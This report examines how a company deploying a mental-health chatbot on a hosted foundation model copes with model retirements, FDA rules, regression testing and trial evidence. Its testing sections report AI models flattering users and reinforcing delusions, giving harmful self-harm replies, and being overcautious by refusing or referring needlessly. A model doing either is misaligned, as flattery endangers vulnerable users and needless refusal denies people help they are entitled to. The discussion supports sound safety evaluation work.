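Usage policies can change too, and they may rule out the product. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API excluded any use that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. Under those terms, a deployer that won FDA authorisation for a chatbot built on the Gemini API would have breached its contract by offering it. A deployer should read the current policies before it writes a system prompt, and again whenever the developer revises them.

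Model developers also withdraw settings, which leaves a prompt-only deployer with even fewer ways to control the model besides its prompt. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Many deployers have used it to make replies more consistent and tests easier to repeat. Google deprecated it in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the October version of its programming interface, which now rejects requests that include it. The company advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead.

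### Running the model oneself

The deployer can avoid retirement dates by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters (weights), and running it on servers the deployer controls. It can record a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, and use it years later to show that the model is still the same. The deployer also has to keep the software that runs the model unchanged, because updating it can alter the replies. Compressing the weights can alter them too.

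A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company does not get this control, because the host can still retire the model, as DigitalOcean does at 14 days' notice. But the deployer can move the same published weights to another host, which nobody can do with GPT-4.1.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. That gap may not matter much for a breathing exercise, but it could matter more when the model has to follow a 2,000-word prompt while a user is in crisis. The deployer would have to test whether it does.

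A deployer may pay about as much to use a provider's model as to run one on rented servers, so cost may not decide the choice. Suppose the app's 40,000 weekly users send 20 messages each, and every request carries 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns 200. That makes 4 billion input tokens and 160 million output tokens a week. At the prices Releasebot lists for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, $1.50 and $7.50 per million, the deployer would pay about $7,200 a week, before any discount for repeated text. If a suitable server rented for $20 an hour, running two all week would cost about $6,700.

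Staff would probably cost more than either, because somebody has to patch the servers, protect the transcripts and respond to failures at any hour. There would also be no supplier to correct a frozen model's faults, such as recommending a helpline that has since closed.

Self-hosting makes most sense for a deployer that already has an engineering team and expects to need FDA authorisation. A small company selling stress exercises is probably better off using a pinned version from a host that keeps versions available for a long time, since running a server full of therapy conversations without enough staff is itself dangerous.

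### Quality rules for bought-in software

If the app is a device, the deployer also has to meet FDA's quality rules. The Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The standard requires a manufacturer to choose suppliers based on their ability to meet its requirements and to check what it buys, more thoroughly where the risk is greater. Where applicable, the manufacturer needs a written agreement that the supplier will notify it before making changes that affect whether the purchased product meets those requirements. When the manufacturer learns of any change to that product, it must determine whether the change affects the device.

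Much of this works for a hosted model. The deployer can write down what it needs from the model, test a pinned version against that list and keep the results. The written agreement is harder, because it depends on the supplier knowing the customer's requirements. A battery maker has a drawing that specifies the voltage, but OpenAI has no document from the deployer stating that replies must never name a disorder, and it could hardly check each release against every customer's requirements. If a release made the model's tone warmer, OpenAI might describe the change as an improvement or not mention it.

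The deployer should also expect FDA to read its file on the supplier, because the new regulation dropped the exception that had kept supplier audit reports out of routine inspections.

In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, revised in 2023, FDA asks the manufacturer to identify the version, explain how it will keep incorrect versions out, say where it will store the software, and plan for maintenance if the developer ends support. For devices whose failure could cause death or serious injury, FDA also recommends an audit of the developer's methods. A chatbot that mishandles a suicidal user could well belong in that group.

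A deployer can specify which version of a model its app uses by pinning the model name. The app can also check the name that OpenAI's interface returns with each reply and stop if it is not the expected one. This check would not catch a change made under the same name, such as OpenAI's September repair to GPT-6 Sol. The deployer also has no copy of the model, so it cannot maintain the model if the developer ends support. A small customer is also unlikely to get the developer to agree to an audit.

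IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, has a category for components of this kind: "software of unknown provenance", usually shortened to SOUP. It covers generally available software that nobody developed for use in a medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records. FDA recognises the standard, although manufacturers may use other methods. Depending on how much harm the software could cause, a manufacturer following the standard has to:

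- identify each SOUP component by title, maker and a unique designator such as a version number
- state what the component must do and how well
- review the maker's published list of known faults
- plan for upgrades, fixes and obsolescence

A foundation model fits the definition easily, but the procedure assumes ordinary software. A changelog mostly announces new features rather than listing known faults. The maker may not fully know the product either. FDA observed in its 2024 paper that the training datasets are often so large that human developers cannot know everything in them. A deployer can require the model never to diagnose, but can only measure how often it does.

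Manufacturers often contain SOUP by using other software to check its output. The invented app has little containment, because the model writes almost everything users read and no filter checks the replies. Adding a filter would be the deployer's most direct way to bring the app closer to the standard. The deployer has few examples to copy. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

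### Contract terms to ask for

A contract can supply some of what the quality rules assume. Hall Render advises companies that depend on third-party models to review their contract terms on versioning, update notices, audit rights, incident response and contingency planning. Standard terms already cover some of these.

| Term to ask for | What standard terms and services offer |
|---|---|
| Notice before retirement | At least 60 days from Anthropic and Microsoft; six months from OpenAI, with exceptions; none for some models on Google's Gemini API |
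| Notice before a change to a model that keeps its name | Changelogs, often published on the day; Microsoft commits to fixed weights |
| A period with old and new versions side by side | About 90 days on Microsoft's global service, but about 30 for reserved regional capacity; elsewhere the notice period, if the replacement is already on sale |
| An error in place of a substitute model | A setting at Microsoft; normal practice at Anthropic and Google Cloud; not for models that the Gemini API reroutes |
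| Access to logs | Stored responses at OpenAI for 30 days by default; a dashboard for some calls at Google |
| Notice of incidents | Usually breaches of personal data; the retirement policies do not cover faults in a model's behaviour |

Above all, the deployer should negotiate for notice when the developer changes a model but keeps its name, since tracking retirement dates won't reveal these changes. Incident notices should cover the model's behaviour as well as data. If the developer discovers that a release has begun encouraging users' delusions, it should tell the deployer that day. The deployer should also keep its own log of every reply with the model name, the date and the version of the system prompt, because the supplier's copy may be gone before a complaint arrives.

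A company the size of the hypothetical deployer may be unable to negotiate any of these terms. It can still choose the supplier whose standard terms come closest to these and ask about paying to keep a model longer. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date. Indemnities, which determine who pays when a user sues, are a separate negotiation.

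### A retirement with 180 days' notice

Suppose that FDA has authorised the hypothetical app on a pinned model, and the deployer gets 180 days' notice that the model will be retired. Suppose too that switching models requires a new FDA decision, though an authorised change plan might avoid this. The deployer spends 30 days testing the replacement and 60 days having clinicians review its conversations, then waits 90 days for FDA. The decision arrives on day 180, as the old model shuts down. If the tests show that the system prompt needs rewriting, the decision will come after the shutdown.

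Ninety days for FDA review is also optimistic. It matches the agency's performance goal for a 510(k), but that goal excludes the time a company takes to answer a request for more information, which can be up to 180 days. For a De Novo request the goal is 150 days, which would lengthen the whole schedule to 240 days.

Recent retirements would have interrupted the same schedule at these points:

| Model | Notice given | Where the deployer would be when access ends |
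|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 183 days | Three days past FDA's decision |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 92 days | Two days into FDA's review |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 60 days | Halfway through the clinicians' review |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Releasebot) | 29 days | One day short of finishing the tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Releasebot) | 14 days | Nearly halfway through the tests |

Deployers therefore have to work back from the earliest possible retirement date, because waiting for the email will usually leave them too little time. Anthropic does not expect to retire Claude Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027, so a deployer using it should start on a successor by 26 March 2027. The first authorisation also takes up part of the model's life. If a model lasts exactly a year and the deployer begins work on the day of its release, the app launches on day 180 and work on the next model has to begin five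 days later. With Microsoft's 18 months, that gap would be about half a year.

The deployer can save some time by giving clinicians the first test conversations while the other tests are still running. It could also keep a second model tested and ready, which would mean doing most of the work twice. Microsoft names a model's official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the model is retired, so the deployer would have to choose the second model itself from those already on sale.

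The deployer also needs a fallback in case the old model is withdrawn before its replacement is ready. A scripted version of the app, with a helpline number and exercises the deployer wrote, needs no foundation model. Users would notice the difference, and some would mind. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back because some paying users said they needed more time to adjust. On 29 January 2026, it gave them 15 days' notice of the final withdrawal (OpenAI, 2026).

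## Testing whether a model update changed the chatbot

A deployer that moves its app to a new model but keeps the same system prompt and crisis detector needs to know whether the app now treats its users worse. It can rarely learn this from release notes. Past updates give some idea of how much can change, and not all of them improved safety.

### What past updates changed

The best-known early evidence that updates can change a model's behaviour has little to do with mental health. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. Nobody uses those versions now, but the study showed that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

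In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model overly agreeable, a trait that can reinforce delusions. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* examined US health records and found many cases after GPT-4o's release in which chatbot use had worsened psychosis, but the study's design could not show that the model was the cause.

GPT-5 drew the opposite complaint that August. *Setting Safe Boundaries for AI in Mental Health* reports that many users found it cold, including people who had come to rely on ChatGPT for emotional support, and that OpenAI moved to make it warmer. A test that only rewarded warmth, or only penalised it, would have missed one of the two problems.

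OpenAI has since published before-and-after figures for one update. On 3 October 2025 it replaced the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, and ran both versions through the same automated tests. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, from 51% to 98% in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 87% to 93% in those where users expressed an intent to harm themselves.

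The two largest gains overstate the improvement because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. Still, the same product name referred to two quite different models within seven weeks.

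OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August version.

The 2026 figures are more useful to a deployer because they follow one product through several updates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August release, gives the share of replies that kept to the company's policies while a simulated user tried to provoke bad ones:

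| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of self-harm replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called this regression statistically significant, but found no matching increase in its experiments with live users and said it would investigate the difference. A deployer using the general model name chat-latest probably received both the improvement and the regression without changing any code. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra handled high-risk requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

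### Outside comparisons of successive versions

OpenAI wrote and graded all of those tests itself. Some outside researchers have also put the same material to successive models. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, took 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ten on each of three subjects, and sent each one 100 times to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They used no system prompt and kept the settings constant. An AI grader then judged what share of the replies was potentially harmful:

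| Subject of prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% |

The oldest model was the safest on these prompts. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, whose app Ash did better overall than all three models, so the company gains when general models look bad. It has a less obvious stake in how OpenAI's models rank against each other. The bigger weakness is the small number of prompts, only ten per subject, however often the researchers repeated them. OpenAI had described the ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.1 as broadly comparable in safety to their predecessors, so whether an update looks harmless can depend on the test.

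For delusions, the trend is better but uneven. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model wrote the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The share of replies with delusion-linked behaviours rose from 32% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% with GPT-5.4 and 11% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

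Adding 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation also raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user from 30% to 41%. A model could therefore pass short tests but become dangerous late in a long conversation.

The starkest reversal was in gpt-5-chat-latest, a model name that a deployer might have requested. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it in early October 2025 with 14 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, and compared the results with a mid-August run of the same scenarios. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as good ones. By October the ratio had reversed, to roughly ten good behaviours for every bad one. Results for GPT-4o hardly differed, which makes it less likely that the test itself had changed. OpenAI's 3 October update may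 explain the shift.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the programming interface as in ChatGPT. ChatGPT has layers that a deployer doesn't get. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single sensitive message, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). A deployer therefore can't infer much about its own app from reassuring ChatGPT results.

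Other studies suggest that a deployer can reasonably expect a new model to be safer, but that exceptions are too common to skip the test. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. *Between Help and Harm* found GPT-5 nano safer than GPT-4o mini in mental health crises. Outside mental health, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models from nine product families with their predecessors on 40 tasks, and the newer model was less safe in four of the families.

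### Public test sets

Researchers have published several test sets that deployers can start from. VERA-MH, which covers suicide risk, is the closest to what they need for a crisis test. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians wrote ten user profiles that differ in suicide risk and in how openly the user talks about it. An AI model played each user, and clinicians rated the resulting conversations.

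| Test set | Contents | Main gap for a deployer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Ten user profiles, up to 20 turns | Suicide risk only | *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* |
| SIM-VAIL | 30 user profiles, up to ten turns | No eating disorder or substance use profiles | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
| DelusionEval | 589 real histories | Only 18 people, mostly talking to GPT-4o | Moore and colleagues |
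| Spiral-Bench | 30 opening prompts, 20 turns | Mostly delusions and conspiracy theories | Kirgis and colleagues |
| Digital hate centre's prompts | 30 prompts and one follow-up | Little resemblance to a therapy conversation | Stamatis and colleagues |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Plainly unsafe requests | Nearly every leading model passes | Stamatis and colleagues |

A test that every model passes cannot show whether an update made the chatbot worse. Every model Stamatis and colleagues tried scored near 100% on SimpleSafetyTests and on a set of attempts to trick models into describing suicide methods. Published tests can also become less informative because developers train new models, deliberately or not, to do well on them.

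Subtle test cases tend to be more informative than obvious ones. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) tested three models on eating disorder questions, with and without background about the user. The models were safest when users wanted help hiding symptoms, which is easy to recognise. They did worse when users asked for ordinary health advice that is harmful to someone with an eating disorder. For example, a user of the invented app might ask for a filling low-calorie lunch, and whether the reply is safe depends on what she said about food the week before.

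None of these sets includes the invented app's 2,000-word prompt, its crisis detector or its CBT exercises. The sets can help a deployer choose between models, but the deployer has to write its own test to find out how a model update changed the app.

### Building a regression test

A regression test is a fixed set of test conversations that the deployer runs on both the old and new versions. Clinicians should write the scenarios, because programmers are likely to imagine a suicidal user as someone who says so openly. VERA-MH's profiles are a good template. Each scenario should state the person's history, level of risk and willingness to disclose, and what the app should do.

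The set also needs ordinary sessions, because a new model could handle them worse and still pass every crisis scenario. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a GPT-4o chatbot that guided artificial users through a treatment based on planning rewarding activities. Clinical experts rated 48 sessions. The chatbot completed every phase, but it did better on the structured steps than on rapport and clinical judgement, and conversations broke down when users were sceptical or mainly wanted information.

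A deployer can run multi-turn tests in two ways. The first is to have an AI model play the user, so that the conversation develops as it would in real life. A presenter from MIT told FDA's advisory committee in November 2025 that this also avoids using real patients' data. But the simulated user reacts to each reply, so the old and new versions soon end up in different conversations. The second is to replay a fixed history, as Moore and colleagues did. This gives both versions the same input, but the app's earlier replies in that history were written by another model. It makes sense to use replay to compare the versions closely and simulation to find failures that build up over time.

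Simulated users sometimes behave implausibly. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while still chatting with GPT-5, which responded positively throughout. Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations were more convincing, and clinicians who read them rated only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial.

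The deployer should test the whole app as users receive it, including the detector and any filters, and send the conversation history in the app's usual format. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real multi-turn conversation differs from a single prompt summarising it in several ways, including whether the model sees its own earlier replies.

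Before the run, the deployer has to write down what counts as a failure, in terms specific enough to leave little room for argument. "Gives no crisis line within two replies of the user describing a plan" and "names a disorder the user has not mentioned" are specific enough, but "responds insensitively" is too vague. Without fixed definitions, a company eager to launch can look at the bad results and decide they were acceptable. The deployer should also decide in advance how large an increase in failures would stop the switch, though for an authorised device the change plan may set that limit.

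An AI model usually grades the conversations first, because there are thousands of them, and clinicians have to check its grades. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their AI grader with 27 clinicians on 488 ratings. Its scores correlated with the clinicians' at 0.49, where 1 is perfect, while the clinicians' scores correlated with each other at only 0.41. OpenAI found that experts reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. An AI grader can therefore agree with clinicians as much as they agree with each other and still be wrong fairly often, which is another reason to define failures concretely.

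The grader and the simulated user should run on their own pinned model versions. Otherwise, an update to the grader could look like a change in the chatbot. The deployer should also run the full test on the old model and save every reply before the provider retires it, since the deployer can't test it afterwards.

### Testing for too much caution

An app could pass every crisis scenario by replying to everything with a helpline number. Such an app would be useless, and users who got the number each time they mentioned a bad day might stop reading it. The test needs scenarios in which referral is the wrong answer, such as a user who says a deadline is killing her, or one who mentions suicidal thoughts from ten years ago and wants to get on with today's exercise. FDA's August discussion paper would count both needless escalation and needless refusal as failures, according to Innolitics' *FDA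 Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

Excess caution can easily be mistaken for safety. Stamatis and colleagues asked each model 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for methods. On the questions that clinicians considered least risky, all three GPT models answered directly every time, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish whether Ash's low rate reflects careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

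The timing of a referral also matters. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over a whole conversation. GPT-4o suggested it mostly in the first few turns and less often after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on. A deployer that recorded only whether a referral occurred would have missed this difference.

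### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the new version passes all 300 independent test conversations. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. The rule of three gives the same answer by dividing three by the number of tests.

All 300 must test the behavior that matters. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found none in which a person at risk had gone without crisis resources, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with missing more than a third of such users.

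Comparing two versions takes more tests. Let p₁ be the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level, the number of tests per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

This formula gives about 765 tests per version for an increase from 1% to 3%, and a slightly more careful one gives 770. With 100 tests per version, the deployer could expect to detect an increase from 1% to about 10%, but would probably miss a much smaller increase.

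The smaller increase, from 1% to 3%, would matter to the invented app. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the app's 40,000 weekly users would include 60 such people, and an app for low mood probably attracts more. If the test rates held in real use, the app would mishandle about one more person every week.

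Testing both versions on the same scenarios can reduce the number needed. If the new model fails every scenario that the old one failed, about 390 are enough, because only scenarios with different results reveal a change. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the deployer still needs about 770.

Few teams have clinicians who can write that many scenarios, and repeating a smaller set is not a full substitute, because runs of the same scenario tend to pass or fail together. Running 30 scenarios ten times each produces 300 conversations but far fewer than 300 independent tests. Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to the six riskiest suicide questions in about 14% of 600 runs, but 81 of those 82 answers came from a single question. If the set had left out that question, the test would have found only one failure.

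Statisticians allow for correlation between repeated runs by dividing the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which ranges from 0 if repeats are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran each simulation three times and found a correlation of 0.75. At that value, ten runs of each of 30 scenarios are equivalent to about 39 independent tests, and even if none fail, they rule out only failure rates above 7% or 8%. Three runs of each of 100 scenarios would also take 300 conversations but would be equivalent to 120 independent tests.

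The 0.75 comes from ten-point scores across nine chatbots, and the figure for pass-or-fail results within one app could well be lower. If it were 0.3, ten runs of 30 scenarios would be worth about 81 independent tests. Repeated runs still help, because a scenario that fails one time in five will usually pass if the deployer runs it only once. But they provide less information about scenarios the deployer didn't think to include.

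Grading errors further increase the number of tests needed. If the AI grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, true failure rates of 1% and 3% would appear as roughly 6% and 7.5%, and telling them apart would take about 3,400 tests per version. Clinicians can remove most of the problem by reviewing every conversation the grader flags, about 100 out of 1,540. They should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the grader missed.

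Most of the budget should go to clinicians' time, because computing is cheap. At the token counts and prices used earlier to compare hosting costs, the app's replies in 1,540 ten-turn conversations would cost about $140. The simulated user and the grader would add to that.

A deployer that still requests its model by a general name cannot test before the switch. It can instead run a small set of test scenarios every night, which Innolitics suggested to FDA in 2024 as a way to catch unannounced changes. A nightly run of 100 independent scenarios has a 63% chance of at least one failure if the true failure rate is 1%, and a 95% chance if it is 3%. One failure on one night is therefore weak evidence of a change, and the deployer would have to track the total over a week or more, by which time thousands of people would have used the changed app.

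### Why a working prompt can fail on the next model

Much of a system prompt corrects one model's tendencies. Suppose the invented app's old model was slow to mention the crisis line, so the deployer told it three times to do so whenever a user sounded hopeless. A new model that follows instructions more literally might give the number to someone who is merely tired of her job. A model that follows long prompts less reliably might name a disorder despite the prompt's ban on doing so.

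There is little direct evidence about moving mental health prompts between models. Chen and colleagues provide a partial precedent. They attribute some of GPT-4's decline on prime numbers to the later version being less responsive to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps. The GPT-4o therapy study recommends several prompt improvements, such as explicit rules for steering a user back to the exercise, but presents them as hypotheses for further testing. They address weaknesses the researchers saw in GPT-4o, and another model may have different ones.

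When the new version fails, the deployer needs to separate the model's effect from the prompt's. It can run the old prompt on both models and then a revised prompt on the new one. If the revision fixes the failures, the deployer should also test it on scenarios that weren't used to write it, because a prompt tuned to 30 known scenarios may still fail on others.

Sometimes no prompt will fully close the gap, because qualities that improve a model in general can make it worse as a mental health chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of general health conversations, against 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, yet it did worse than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm. OpenAI doesn't specify which update of the older model received the HealthBench score, so the two comparisons may involve different versions. Still, a test that rewards complete and accurate answers could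 easily miss how a model behaves when a user keeps pressing it about self-harm.

Offering to do more is helpful in a general assistant but can be a problem in a mental health chatbot. When Stamatis and colleagues tested prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that suggested a follow-up rose from 20% with GPT-5 to 44% with GPT-5.1 and 90% with GPT-5.2. Validation and empathy carry a similar risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce overt harm might also make users more dependent on it.

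A deployer that finds such a regression can add a filter, choose a different model or stay on its pinned version until the provider retires it. If the new model handles crises better but teaches the exercises worse, clinicians will have to decide which matters more for the app's users, because the failure rates alone can't determine that.

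## What evidence regulators ask for before and after release

A deployer can use a regression test to check whether a new version of its app behaves worse than the old one, but the test doesn't measure whether either version helps people with depression. FDA expects evidence of benefit before it authorises a treatment. Since 2025 it has been asking outsiders what evidence of benefit a chatbot built on a foundation model should provide, and it has not yet decided.

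### The depression chatbot FDA put to its advisers

On 6 November 2025, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot built on a large language model. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the chatbot is for adults aged 22 and over who have major depressive disorder and are not in therapy. The patient in the scenario has consistently refused therapy but is willing to try software, and uses it alone at home.

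Committee members thought a prescribed mental health chatbot could bring therapy to people sooner, especially in rural areas. They worried that it might invent facts, drift or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly to rule out substance use or a metabolic condition as the cause of the symptoms. They also wanted the patient and clinician to agree in advance on what to do if the symptoms got worse.

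The committee had doubts about trials that compare a chatbot with a waitlist. According to FDA's published minutes, members wanted stronger comparison groups and few exclusions, so that participants resemble real patients. They also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, such as how well people function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses a safety event. Testing would start under clinician oversight and proceed in steps.

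Members wanted the label to state plainly that the user is talking to an AI, and to include crisis information, privacy details, warnings about overuse and an account of how the company showed that the product works. Several thought it could also name the foundation model. A deployer that requests its model by a general name would then have to correct the label every time that name pointed to a new release.

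The committee wanted the manufacturer to keep collecting the same kinds of data after release as it had before authorisation, and to track them over time. It also wanted the manufacturer to check for overuse and for any shift away from the intended use, and to make information about the patient's use available to the prescriber.

FDA then asked how the advice would change if the manufacturer expanded the product's use.

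| Expanded use | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis of depression | Mild cases only, a reliable check of the diagnosis, evidence equal to that for supervised use, long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, a way to stop or escalate when risk is high |
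| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions related to sadness | A very high bar of evidence and long-term research |
| Prescription use by patients aged 21 or under | Large controlled trials run by specialists, continuous clinician oversight, a design suited to each age group |

The committee was strongly uncomfortable with over-the-counter or autonomous use by minors. It only advises FDA, but its view of over-the-counter use counts against the invented app's most ambitious advertisement, "CBT for your depression, with no waiting list". The app would have no prescriber, and its users would in effect diagnose themselves.

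Comparison groups matter in this field because many participants in behavioural health studies improve on a placebo, according to FDA's briefing for the meeting. FDA therefore typically sees randomised trials in which the control group gets a sham product that matches the real one in everything except the therapeutic element. In a prompt-only chatbot, that element is mostly the system prompt, so the deployer could give the control group the same foundation model with a prompt that keeps the conversation friendly but leaves out CBT. The difference between the groups might be small, because a foundation model can console people and explain CBT without special instructions.

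### What the Therabot trial proves after the model changes

Therabot, a fine-tuned chatbot from Dartmouth, has some of the best trial evidence of any generative therapy product. Its developers first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but these models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The developers then had experts write new training dialogues based on cognitive behavioral therapy.

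Heinz, Mackin and colleagues reported the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, either to four weeks of Therabot or to a waitlist. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waitlist. Therabot users also improved more on anxiety and eating disorder symptoms.

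A waitlist group gets no substitute for the chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of CBT from the effect of having something attentive to talk to. The trial also tested the chatbot together with human oversight. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told FDA's committee that his team monitored every message in near real time for safety and intervened clinically when needed. If the invented app's 40,000 weekly users each sent 20 messages a week, staff would have 800,000 to read. At ten seconds each, that would take about 2,200 hours a week, or 55 full-time reviewers. A company that dropped the review to save money would be selling a product the trial had not tested.

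Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the same meeting that no high-quality evidence shows generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That is a harsh assessment of the Therabot trial, but a single comparison with a waitlist, under human supervision, is weak evidence for releasing a product to tens of thousands of people without supervision.

If the developer replaces the underlying model, the trial is still good evidence that people will use a CBT chatbot and that this kind of content can help. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the benefit or the risk of a dangerous reply, since both depend on what the new model writes. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, advised the committee that experts should keep checking whether the dialogue stays faithful to the therapy as models evolve, and that any new therapeutic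 strategy needs a separate trial.

Repeating the whole trial for each model would be slow. Suppose the deployer wants to show that the new version is no more than 0.2 standard deviations worse than the old one, which is a small difference. If the two versions are in fact equally good, then for an 80% chance of success at a one-sided 2.5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people

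The trial would need 784 people in total, nearly four times as many as the Therabot trial. Recruiting them, treating them for several weeks and analysing the results could take most of the year that a model developer may keep the new version available.

The practical alternative is to combine the old trial with tests showing that the new version behaves the same way, but it is hard to know which behaviour to preserve. The advisory committee noted that the relationship between engagement, adherence, symptoms and outcomes may not be well understood. If the benefit comes from completing exercises, a model that chats more and assigns fewer exercises could lose that benefit and still pass every safety test. A small bridging study that tracks symptoms for a few weeks after switching models would at least detect a large loss of benefit.

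### What FDA has authorised so far

At the advisory meeting, Pamela Scott, an assistant director at the FDA, listed nine authorised digital treatments for mental health, none of which uses AI. Six are prescription-only computerised behavioural therapies. They include Rejoyn, for symptoms of major depression in people taking antidepressants, and Daylight, for generalised anxiety disorder. The other three treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

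To sell a product in the behavioural therapy category, a manufacturer must supply clinical performance data, test and analyse its software for hazards, and meet labelling requirements. Scott also showed a table of hazards for generative products. She listed an escalation plan and automatic emergency detection as possible controls for a missed crisis, but put only a question mark for misread medical symptoms and poor therapeutic content.

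A standalone generative chatbot would differ from Rejoyn in both technology and intended use, so its manufacturer would struggle to use Rejoyn as a predicate for a 510(k). Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued at the meeting that 510(k) review is inappropriate for these products and that FDA should require randomised trials under the De Novo or premarket approval route.

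Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds that none appears to be generative. MedTech Dive gave a similar account in September 2026. But Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reports that the agency cleared a product from UpDoc on 23 December 2025 (510(k) number K253281). Innolitics describes the product as a narrow function that uses a language model under clinician supervision, with a conversational interface and "a deterministic protocol on the inside".

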